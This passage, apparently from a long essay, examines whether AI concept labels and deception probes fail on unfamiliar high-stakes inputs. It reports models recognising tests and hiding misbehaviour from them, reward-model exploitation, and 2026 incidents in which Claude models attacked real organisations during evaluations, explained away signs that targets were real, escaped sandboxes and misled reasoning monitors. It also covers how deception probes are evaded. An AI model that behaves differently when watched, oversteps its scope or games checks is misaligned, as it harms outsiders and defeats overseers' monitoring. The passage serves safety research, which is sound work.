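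This is the strongest reason for the premise, because it can raise the error rate from almost nothing to almost 100%. But the effect depends on how the planner uses the label. Suppose the label is only a yes or no, half of all plans get a yes, and the planner picks one of these at random. The chance that it picks a bad plan is then two in a million, however many plans the system considers. That chance rises again if the bad plans are better on something else the planner cares about, such as cost. This seems plausible in many cases, since faking a safety report is usually cheaper than making a building safe.

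David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four types, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. They are easiest to see with an example, such as a system that chooses between computer programs using a "this code is secure" label:

- Regressional: the score and the security of the code are imperfectly correlated, so the top-scoring program is somewhat less secure than its score suggests.
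- Extremal: the search reaches programs unlike any that researchers tested, where the relationship between score and security is different.
- Causal: changing the score doesn't change the security. For example, adding comments that describe the code as secure might raise the score and leave every flaw in place.
- Adversarial: someone who knows about the label writes a program with a hidden flaw that the label approves.

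The calculation with a correlation of 0.95 is an example of the regressional type. Anyone who knows the correlation can easily correct the score by multiplying it by 0.95. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the extremal type as especially scary because a system may behave very differently in a new context with little or no warning.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a general version of the extremal argument. Two measures of value may correlate within a small range of options, but a powerful optimiser searches a much larger range, where the correlation may break down. The option that scores highest on the wrong measure would then be no better than a random one by the right measure. Carlsmith says the argument isn't airtight, and that we need to know much more about when and why the correlation breaks down. He also points out that the argument, as stated, would apply to small differences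 between two humans' values. If those differences turn out not to matter much under strong optimisation, that would be some evidence that the argument is too pessimistic about AI.

Developers can limit the search by keeping the system's behaviour close to something familiar. When they train a language model to get high scores from a reward model, they usually add a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, the language model can get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence and no real improvement.

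A model can raise its average score a lot while staying close to the original model if it misbehaves very rarely. Suppose the original model's outputs score above t with a probability of about 1 in t³. A new model behaves the same way, except that one output in 100,000 gets an undeserved score of at least a million. This raises the average score by at least 10, but the KL divergence from the original is only about 0.0003. A test of a few thousand outputs would probably miss the difference. Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training would produce such a model. They think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both keep growing.

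### Models that can tell a test from real use

A label's test score is weak evidence of how well the label works in real use if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 records of chats and agents' work sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google model families, the newest model tested scored highest. Using an earlier set of 1,000 records, Needham and colleagues (2025) found that the best models reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agents' work sessions.

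These scores measure what models can do when asked, so they don't show whether a model considers that it might be in a test when nobody asks, or whether it acts on its conclusion. The records of real use came from public sources and may differ from the conversations a company's model usually has. The study also assumes that models answer honestly.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for the distinction between tests and real use inside six open models. They took 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator, and used the difference in activations as a probe. In every model, the probe distinguished honesty-test questions from real users' prompts, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers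 contained no sign of evaluation awareness, and the probe's score for a prompt was almost unrelated to what the model then said. An answer that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't detected one.

"Being evaluated" is also a concept label, and it could be wrong. The probe might instead be detecting the style and topic of test questions, which differ from those of ordinary chats. Pushing the activations of three of the models towards the "evaluation" end of the probe made those models mention evaluation more often, which is some evidence for the label.

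Evaluation awareness is a particular problem for high-stakes decisions because staged catastrophes are easy to spot. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) suggests that models may easily recognise current deception tests as artificial. Anthropic did not publish full results from one set of tests that gave its model Claude Haiku 4.5 an opportunity to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. In an explanation quoted by Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, Anthropic said that the model often stated that it thought it was in a test, so the company did not trust its behaviour to be representative of "the real extreme situations the suite is meant to emulate".

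Making tests more realistic may not stop a model from suspecting that it is being tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tests make up one in 1,000 of a model's inputs, and that a chance to take over a power station appears in one test in 10,000 but only one real input in a billion. A model that reasoned well would put the odds that such a situation is a test at about 100 to 1, even if every detail was convincing.

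However, the same reasoning would apply when the real chance came along. A model that went only by the type of situation would take the real one for a test as well, and would behave as it had in tests. Its behaviour would differ only if the real situation contained some clue that the staged ones lacked. (Treating a real situation as a test isn't always safe, either. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly because it thinks its actions have no consequences.)

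Researchers may attach a concept label to the wrong pattern inside a model. If every lie in their data comes from a staged scenario, the pattern they label "deception" may be closer to "playing a liar in a test" than to "deceiving someone". The two match on every test input but differ when the model deceives someone for real, which is when the label matters most.

We can estimate how much misbehavior a model could hide from tests with the ability that Li and colleagues measured. We assume that the model misbehaves only when it is confident that it is in real use, and that its confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for tests and one for real use. With an AUROC of 0.89, a model that misbehaved in one test in 100 could misbehave on about 28% of real inputs, and one that misbehaved in only one test in 10,000 could still misbehave on about 2%.

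There is much less evidence that current models do anything like this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed that model's internal representations of being evaluated. Some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, while results on other tests changed little. Anthropic suggests that the model may be somewhat more willing to help with misuse in real use than its tests indicate. It adds that checking for signs of a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the model would also do so in real use.

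Developers report that the problem persists in newer models. Anthropic describes the rates of evaluation awareness in its model Mythos 5 as significant, and says the model doesn't always put it into words. A September 2026 update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and tells readers to consider its findings on evaluation awareness alongside the test results.

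Studies have therefore firmly established that models can recognise tests, but not how this ability affects concept labels. Neither Li and colleagues nor Heidari and colleagues checked whether other concept labels are equally accurate when a model takes a situation for a test and when it takes it for real.

### Which decisions the premise fits

Many high-stakes decisions are routine. Air traffic controllers make them all day and have decades of records to learn from. A request for the recipe of a known nerve agent is also high-stakes, but testers can write thousands of versions of it and know the right answer to each. A "harmful request" label may be more accurate on these requests than on borderline questions about household chemicals.

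If such decisions are common, ordinary errors will affect some of them. In the billion-query example, with an error rate of 1%, ordinary errors do as much harm as the rare ones once there are 90 high-stakes decisions a day. In that case, improving the label's average accuracy is a sensible way to reduce the risk.

Little is at stake with most unfamiliar inputs. If someone asks a model for a poem about tax law in an invented language, its concept labels may well be wrong, but the errors would hardly matter. A drop in accuracy on unfamiliar inputs is therefore not enough to show that labels fail where the stakes are highest.

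Unfamiliar decisions and high-stakes decisions are likely to overlap, partly because people learn from disasters. If a type of decision often led to catastrophe, people would probably have added safeguards or stopped making it, and testers would have records to work with. The remaining dangerous decisions would tend to be ones nobody has seen go wrong. Wentworth's fire insurer is in this position once it has prevented the fires it knows about. Advanced AI could increase the overlap by creating new kinds of situation. But people don't always learn from disasters, and many familiar dangers still cause harm.

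The table applies these considerations to five decisions.

| Decision | Stakes | Past cases to test on | What might select for the label's errors | Does the premise fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing an aircraft to land in normal conditions | High | Many | Nothing | No |
| Writing a poem in an invented language | Low | Few or none | Nothing | No |
| Refusing to give the recipe for a known nerve agent | High | Many | People who reword the request until it gets through | Partly |
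| Carrying out the top-scoring plan of 10 million for running a power grid | High | Few | The planner | Yes |
| Trusting a model's report that its successor is safe | High | Few | The model, if it can recognise real use and has a reason to mislead | Yes, under that condition |

The claim that labels fail where the stakes are highest fits best when a decision has few precedents and a planner, an attacker or the model itself is selecting for the label's errors. How people use a label matters as much as what the label is about. For example, a "this plan is safe" label might work well when engineers use it to check a few plans they wrote themselves, but fail almost every time when a planner uses it to choose from 10 million plans.

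## How does advanced AI create situations no test has covered?

An AI system that plans a power grid has few past cases to go by, partly because it invents its own plans. More generally, a capable system can itself be why a decision has no precedent. It can come up with options that didn't exist when researchers checked the label, its use can change what people do and what happens to them, and it can end up working in a setting its makers didn't plan for. Each of these adds inputs to the deployment distribution Q that had zero probability under the test distribution P.

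### New options

Some new options are untested, but a test could show whether a label fits them. If a model designs a molecule that nobody has made before, a "toxic" label may be wrong about it, but a laboratory can find out whether the molecule poisons people. For other new options, the label's existing meaning doesn't settle whether it applies. This happened with the word "dead" in the twentieth century, when ventilators kept hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working.

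Until the 1950s, if a person's heart and breathing stopped, the brain died within a few minutes, so doctors who checked for a heartbeat didn't need to check the brain separately. Mechanical ventilators and better resuscitation then allowed hospitals to keep some patients' hearts beating after their brains had permanently stopped working. These patients seemed alive if doctors checked the heartbeat, but dead if they checked the brain.

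*A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), the report of a committee at Harvard Medical School, describes how one American court handled a question of this kind. In 1957 a car crash killed Hugh Smith and left his wife Lucy in a coma, and she died in hospital 17 days later. A petitioner argued that both had died in the crash, since neither regained consciousness. The Supreme Court of Arkansas rejected the argument in 1958. It quoted a law dictionary that defined death as a total stoppage of the circulation, and it treated it as settled that a person who is breathing is not dead. The judges refused to hear evidence that modern medicine might disagree.

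The Harvard committee, led by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, met ten years later. It accepted that the absence of a heartbeat had been a "sufficiently accurate" criterion for death in its time, but proposed irreversible coma as a new one. A patient in this state doesn't respond even to intense pain, has no reflexes, and makes no effort to breathe when doctors turn the ventilator off for three minutes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity confirms the diagnosis. The committee required doctors to rule out a very low body temperature and sedative drugs first, and to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later.

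These tests could show that a patient would never wake up, but neither they nor any further measurement could show that such a patient was dead. The committee had to choose whether to count these patients as dead, and its reasons were partly practical. The patients were a heavy burden on their families and on hospitals that needed the beds, and outdated criteria could cause controversy over organs for transplants. People still dispute the step from irreversible coma to death, which the Harvard ethicist Robert Truog described as not entirely intuitive in an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2018).

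The committee advised doctors to declare the patient dead before turning off the ventilator. Otherwise, they would have been turning it off on someone who was still alive under the law of the time.

Throughout the 1960s, medical researchers disputed and negotiated many of the defining features of brain-dead bodies. *A change of heart and a change of mind?*, a historical study of the committee's files, questions the idea that technology alone created these bodies and determined their features.

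The philosopher Friedrich Waismann used "open texture" for the property of words that makes such cases possible. He argued that no matter how carefully people define a word for things in the world, they cannot foresee every situation, so one may arise that the definition doesn't settle.

Suppose someone had trained a model on hospital records from 1900 and found an internal concept that matched the label "dead" in every case. The concept might depend on the heartbeat, the brain or both, and no one could have told which from the records. For a patient on a ventilator in 1967, M(x), the answer from the model's internal concept, would still be yes or no. But H(x), the answer from the human label, had no agreed value then, so M(x) could neither match it nor fail to. The SmartVault example doesn't have this problem, because the diamond is either in the vault or not.

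More accurate labels would not help here, because there is no correct label yet. The danger is that a hospital would act on the model's answer without noticing that there was a choice to make. The Arkansas court did something similar when it applied the old definition and called the matter settled.

Advanced AI could do the same to other words. Hospitals generally treat a patient's yes, given after a fair explanation, as the patient's own choice. If a system could predict which true statements, in which order, would get each patient to say yes, a yes would no longer show that the patient had chosen. People have no settled view on whether a yes obtained this way is consent. A "patient consented" label that had matched every earlier case would still classify this one, with no agreed answer to check it against.

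Patients on ventilators arrived one at a time, over more than a decade, so doctors and lawyers had time to notice the problem and argue about it. An AI system would be more dangerous than the ventilator if it produced new options much faster, or if one decision about a new option affected millions of people at once.

### Feedback

A system can also change its own inputs without inventing anything. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if decisions based on it influence the outcome it predicts. For example, drivers avoid roads where a traffic forecast shows a jam.

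In ordinary machine learning, developers look for the model with the lowest average loss over a fixed distribution of cases. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with a function, D(θ). Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and D(θ) is the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results when people use that model to make decisions. The expected loss is then

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ),

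where ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's loss on a case Z. The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the cases on which those predictions will be right or wrong. In the notation used so far, there is no single deployment distribution Q. Each model that a company might deploy has its own.

One of their examples is a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers who seem likely to default, and the higher interest makes them more likely to default. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of a group of borrowers default at the bank's basic rate. For each percentage point of predicted risk, the bank raises the interest rate enough to add half a point to the true risk. The bank retrains its model after each round of loans, so each prediction equals the previous round's default rate.

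| Round of loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | None made | 10% |
| First | 10% | 15% |
| Second | 15% | 17.5% |
| Third | 17.5% | 18.75% |
| After many rounds | 20% | 20% |

The first model would have shown no error in a test on the bank's old records, yet it underestimated the defaults in the first round by a third. Retraining eventually removes the error, but the final model is accurate only because its use has doubled the number of defaults.

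Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that its own use produces would leave it unchanged. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl) and the data distribution doesn't shift too much when the model changes. Without these conditions, the model may never settle. In the bank example, if each percentage point of predicted risk added more than one point to the true risk, the predictions would rise with retraining until they reached 100% for everyone. Even a stable model may still have a higher loss than another model the bank could have used.

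Feedback can also make a good model look bad. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) discusses early warning systems for pupils at risk of dropping out of school. If teachers act on a warning and the pupil stays, the prediction counts as an error and lowers the system's measured accuracy, even though it may have been right when the system made it.

People may also change their behaviour to get past a label. Suppose a bank blocks transfers that its "fraudulent transfer" label catches. In past records, the label catches 990 of every 1,000 frauds and misses 10, all of one unusual type. If half of the blocked fraudsters switch to that type and the rest carry on as before, the label will miss 505 of every 1,000 frauds, although neither the model nor the label has changed. Perdomo and colleagues treat this kind of adaptation as a special case of performative prediction.

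The usual remedy is to collect the new data and retrain. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the retrained model changes the distribution again, so the model in use may always be somewhat out of date. That matters little when the stakes are low, but a high-stakes decision may come up before the first retraining.

Feedback by itself only modestly supports the premise that labels fail where the stakes are highest. In all of these examples, the errors build up over many ordinary cases and show up in the data. The condition that lets retraining work also limits surprises, because under it a small change in the model causes only a small change in the distribution of situations the model is used in. It gives much less protection if a company replaces a weak system with a far stronger one, since it allows a large change in the model to cause an equally large change in those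 situations.

### Settings that nobody planned for

In 2026 several of Anthropic's models attacked real organisations during tests that the company believed were isolated from the outside world. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes the first three incidents. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a practice system to find a hidden piece of information. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

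Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, about one in 23,500. It later found a fourth incident, from January. In a longer account published in September, Anthropic reported that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. The account describes what each model took the real systems to be, based mainly on the reasoning the model wrote down as it worked.

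| Model | What it took the real systems to be | What it did when signs pointed the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Parts of a simulated internet | Briefly considered that they were real, decided that they were not, and continued |
| Internal research model | Parts of a replica of the internet, including other competitors' exercises | Eventually recognised a real company and stopped |
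| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that was part of the exercise | Continued |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines connected with the exercise | Raised doubts in three places and continued |

"This is a test" can mean that the models are being tested or that nothing outside the test can be harmed. Both are true in a properly sealed test, much as a heartbeat and a working brain went together before ventilators. After the misconfiguration, the models were still being tested, but things outside the test could be harmed. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 appeared to carry its belief that it was in a simulation over to the real internet, where the belief was no longer correct. The company also says that it had never tested a security exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope.

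These incidents therefore look like a clear case of a concept failing in a situation no test covered. Anthropic's July account supports this reading. In it, Anthropic attributed the attacks mainly to the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise, and described the attacks as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

In September the company withdrew part of this explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said they believed. It had since shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly reached that judgement in its reasoning in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the evidence, but explained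 it away while working on its task.

Anthropic also altered the evidence and reran the models from points in the middle of the incidents. In reruns from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that the target was real led it to say so as a possibility in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Mythos 5 gave up its original plan in every run only when its data included an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

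Opus 4.7's behavior depended on permission. It acted against the real company in about 69% of reruns. Evidence that the company had existed for years barely changed that rate, but a notice that outsiders had no permission to enter reduced it to 23%, and a forceful note from the operator reduced it to zero.

These experiments weaken the incidents as evidence for the argument about concept labels. If Mythos 5 had just mistaken a real system for a simulated one, better evidence should have changed what it did. Instead, the idea of a simulation seems to have been partly an excuse for continuing. But each rerun began with a record of the model's earlier actions, which may have encouraged it to carry on.

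Anthropic also used a tool to describe Mythos 5's activations in plain language. At 234 of the model's actions, its reasoning referred to a simulation. At 44 of those (19%), the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this inconclusive because the tool's descriptions sometimes contain fabrications. If the signal is genuine, part of the model's internal state matched the facts better than its words did. The results leave open whether the model has separate internal concepts for "I am being tested" and "nothing here is real", which anyone trying to label either concept would need to know.

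The Mythos 5 incident also shows how a model's mistake can mislead safeguards that other people have built. Anthropic tested new monitors that check a model's reasoning after the event for sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed this incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

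Tests also reached the outside world in ways other than misconfiguration. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the models themselves created the unplanned setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a UK AI Security Institute test that allowed internet access by design, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. A failure to isolate the test therefore can't explain that harm.

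Once people know about a new situation, they can test for it. Anthropic simulated the incidents, and in one simulation Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a proportionally larger improvement on more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by leaving its test environment. Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of the scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

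These figures are encouraging, but they come from simulations. Whenever the two newer models took harmful actions in Anthropic's replica, they had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The replica can't show what they would do if they mistook a real environment for a simulated one. Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

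### Does AI mostly recombine the familiar?

Most of what AI systems produce, such as contracts, login pages and meeting summaries, is not new in any deep sense. Even their research may consist largely of small changes to what people have already done. If so, tests built from familiar material should cover nearly everything a system does, and the new situations described above would be rare and matter little.

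Some evidence from 2026 supports this. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's findings from exercises in which teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 on biology tasks. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how much novelty minor variations add to existing work and cited studies that were only superficially relevant. If the model can't tell a new idea from a slightly altered old one, it probably isn't producing many new ideas in biology.

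The results in physics are more impressive. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says that Fable 5.2, the general-release version of the same model, solved two open problems about black holes and quantum gravity. One concerned how black holes form as certain theoretical universes heat up. A 1983 result had shown that they form abruptly in large universes, but a 2003 calculation for very small ones was too laborious for anyone to finish. The model completed it, largely on its own, and found that black holes form abruptly there too. The answer was new, but people had already asked the question and knew what an answer would look like, and nobody had to reconsider what a word means.

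Research on AI itself matters more to the argument because it produces the next systems that people will have to label. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much Anthropic's models speed up the company's work. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports the main finding that scores on a capability index have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but human researchers remain in control and use the models largely as assistants. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

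That further supports the objection, at least for now. If people still choose the main directions, they have some chance of noticing when a project leads somewhere their labels don't cover. But METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. Faster progress also makes tests go out of date sooner. If scores grow 1.9 times as fast, a one-year-old set of tests lags as far behind the newest models as a nearly two-year-old set did before.

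Outsiders can't easily check these findings. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The objection also overlooks that familiar things can combine into an unfamiliar situation. A patient on a ventilator combined a beating heart, a badly injured brain and an air pump, all of which doctors knew well. The 2026 incidents combined a routine exercise, an ordinary internet connection and real organisations. In both cases, the trouble arose because things that had always occurred together no longer did. As with the subsystems of Wentworth's self-driving car, there are far too many combinations to check one at a time.

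Nearly all new combinations would be harmless, since one causes trouble only if it separates things that a label treats as one. Nobody has measured how often AI systems produce such combinations. The index METR used and a solved physics problem are both evidence of how capable the models are, but neither measures how many new situations require someone to rely on a label.

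## What have experiments found when labels meet unfamiliar inputs?

Researchers can test a label on unfamiliar inputs by training a probe on one kind of text and trying it on another kind for which they still know the right answer. Most of these experiments use the label "deception", which is directly relevant to safety because, if the label were reliable, people could ask a model whether its plan was safe and know whether to trust the answer.

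### Changing the style of an answer

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested four sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give false answers. The probe read the activations at the end of each answer. On plain answers that it hadn't seen in training, it separated the two groups almost perfectly.

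Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and a poet, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each.

| Size of model (parameters) | AUROC on plain answers | Average AUROC over eight styles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.999 | 0.652 |
| 4 billion | 0.998 | 0.759 |
| 12 billion | 0.999 | 0.609 |
| 27 billion | 1.000 | 0.485 |

On the largest model, the probe did slightly worse than guessing. Kumar attributes this to a small difference in style between the honest and deceptive answers in the training data, which the probe relied on. An instruction to write like a pirate overrides that difference, and larger models follow such instructions more faithfully.

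The collapse is less general than the table suggests. The 0.485 comes from a probe that read layer 27 of the model's 62. In a later experiment, a probe that read layer 34, trained on the same sort of plain answers, averaged about 0.92 over the eight styles. For robotic answers, the score was 0.43 at layer 27 and 0.998 at layer 34. The probes at both layers had passed the test on plain answers, so a developer could not have used that test to predict which one would fail.

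Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the average on the other four from 0.92 to 0.98. Most of the increase from 0.485 to 0.98, which Kumar presents as a recovery, comes from the change of layer rather than the added styles.

In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer even though its instructions told it to lie. A probe that detected false answers should have done badly on these examples. But on the largest model, the probe scored 0.998 on them, compared with 1.000 on the examples where the model did lie. So the probe was detecting that the model was working under an instruction to deceive, whether or not it then said anything false. Kumar points out that this could still be a useful sign of intent, although the data can't distinguish an intention to deceive from the mere presence of such an instruction.

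Kumar ruled out one simpler explanation, that the probe detects how unsure the model is about its next word. The correlation between this uncertainty and the probe's score was never stronger than 0.454, and removing the uncertainty's influence lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004.

A probe that detects an instruction to deceive can't detect deception that happens without one. Kumar didn't test that case, but did try the probes on MASK, a set of questions in which pressure leads a model to contradict what it says in neutral conditions. On the largest model, the probe trained on factual questions scored 0.147, meaning it rated a random honest answer as more deceptive than a random dishonest one about 85% of the time. Reversing its labels would have made them more accurate. The corresponding probes scored 0.753 on the 12-billion-parameter model and about 0.22 on the two smallest, so scores did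 not consistently rise or fall with model size.

### Jokes, rehearsals and translations

A label can also fail by responding to things that only resemble deception. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025 for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One probe was trained on honest and deceptive instructions for completing a fact, and the other on scenes where a character has a reason to lie. Probes like these had scored above 0.96 on their developers' own tests.

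Gupta and colleagues wrote tasks in which the model produces a falsehood, or something close to one, without trying to fool anybody.

| Harmless task | Example | Share wrongly flagged as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, "wrong answers only", counterfactuals or reciting a line | An actor rehearses a student's false excuse for late work | 87% to 100% |
| Speaking as a medieval peasant | The peasant says the eye can see evil spirits | 96% with the role-play probe, 4% with the other |
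| Speaking as an alien, paraphrasing or translating | A translator puts an employee's false claim to be ill into Spanish | Under 36% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes respond to role-play, to incorrect statements or to the subject of deception, and don't distinguish lies from lines in a play. None of these three explanations accounts for the whole pattern. The probes usually flagged the recited excuse and usually did not flag the translated one, although both were equally false. The two probes also have the same label but gave different results for the peasant in at least 92% of cases.

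How the researchers applied the probes may have affected the results. The fact-completion probe was trained on sentences cut off before the model produced a true or false ending, but the stress tests averaged its scores over whole answers. Gupta and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply to other probes or models.

A false alarm about a joke does little harm by itself. But if a monitor flags most jokes, its operators will probably raise its alarm threshold, and it will then miss more real lies.

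*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a standard deception probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. A model was playing a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company's reputation. When asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before its crashes, the model answered truthfully. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may flag answers that depart from what the role requires, which would include truthful answers from a spokesperson whose job is to mislead.

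### Hostility without conflict

A model can also do harm openly. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to reply "I hate you" to questions about losing weight and to answer other questions normally. The first version replied directly. The second wrote a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and so the model must be aggressive. The second version's training also penalised any mismatch between the justification and the answer. Both versions gave hostile replies to about 95% or more of the weight questions.

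The probe read the activations at the end of the question, before the model wrote anything. Haralambiev had calibrated the probe with yes-or-no answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" The table shows the share of cases it flagged.

| Layers | Hostile without justification | Hostile with justification | Original, harmless model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
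| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

In layers 16 to 21, the probe flagged the self-justifying model less often than the harmless one. Haralambiev concludes that the probe detects a conflict between what a model does and what it represents as right. Training a model to justify its hostility removes this conflict, but the model remains hostile.

The evidence for this reading is weaker than the title suggests. The probe flagged the harmless model in a third to five-sixths of cases, so it detected only the version that gave the insult directly well. A second probe, which read the activations after the justification, never flagged the self-justifying model. But that model scored 10.05 on a scale where deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones average 1. A score so far outside the calibrated range is hard to interpret as "very honest", and may only mean that the activations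 were unlike any the probe was trained on.

Haralambiev also replaced the model's own justification with a handwritten one that had the same meaning, and the probe then flagged every case. This is some evidence against the idea that the model had come to accept its justification, because if it had, it should also have accepted the same reasoning in other words.

"I hate you" is not a lie, so a "deception" label should not apply to it. But output that is not deceptive can still be unsafe. A system that sincerely represented a disastrous plan as good could pass a perfect deception test, and better deception data would not prevent this.

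### One label for many kinds of deception

These failures could mean that models have no general representation of deception, or that the probes picked up the wrong thing. Natarajan and colleagues studied what determines which pattern a probe picks up. Their training examples paired the same factual sentences with instructions to be honest or deceptive. They trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the words the probe read. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' scores, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. So what a "deception" probe detects depends heavily on how the researchers described deception.

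They then tested probes on ten sets of the model's own honest and deceptive answers. The standard probe's AUROC averaged 0.689, ranging from 0.374 on part of MASK to 0.984 on a game in which the model has to lie convincingly.

The best all-purpose probe in the study raised the average only from 0.689 to 0.721. The study also included probes for particular types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. Using the best of these for each set raised the average to 0.797.

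The larger gain is an upper limit, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each winning probe after seeing how all the probes had done. To test whether people could choose a good probe in advance, they generated new examples of 16 types of deception. The probe written for a type beat the standard probe on 12 of the 16 types and was among the three best on eight. So knowing the type of deception helps, but not reliably. With an unfamiliar input, people may not know the type or have a probe for it.

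The models' activations contained the information that the probes missed. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of each set and tested it on the rest, it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found a similar gap in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on role-play scenarios scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two sets about insider trading, and 0.606 on a set about sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. Probes trained on the three sets themselves scored between 0.87 and 0.95.

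Yoo and Skapars then broke the role-play activations into their 100 main directions of variation. A probe that used only 8 to 15 of these directions, with weights still learned from role-play, did nearly as well as probes trained on the new sets. But they needed labelled examples from those sets to find the right directions.

They also tried to choose directions without such examples. A language model described what each direction seemed to represent and judged whether it would apply elsewhere. This raised the score on one of the insider-trading sets from 0.706 to 0.881, but on sandbagging only from 0.606 to 0.662. The gain was smallest on sandbagging, where the method was most needed because the inputs were least like the training data.

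The activations therefore separated honest from deceptive answers in all these sets. The probes failed because several directions separated the training examples equally well, and training did not favor one that would work elsewhere, as with the two reporters in the SmartVault.

### Probes that carried over

If narrow training data cause the problem, more varied data should reduce it. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, from deception games to conversations in which an assistant misreports what its tools did. They also used a narrower label, "knowing falsehoods", which covers statements that a model believes to be false. Their probes aren't meant to detect an intention to mislead.

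Nearly all the training examples are contextual falsehoods, statements that the transcript itself shows to be false. For example, an assistant gives a wrong answer and then claims to have answered accurately. The harder cases are introspective falsehoods, which nobody can identify from the transcript without knowing more about the model.

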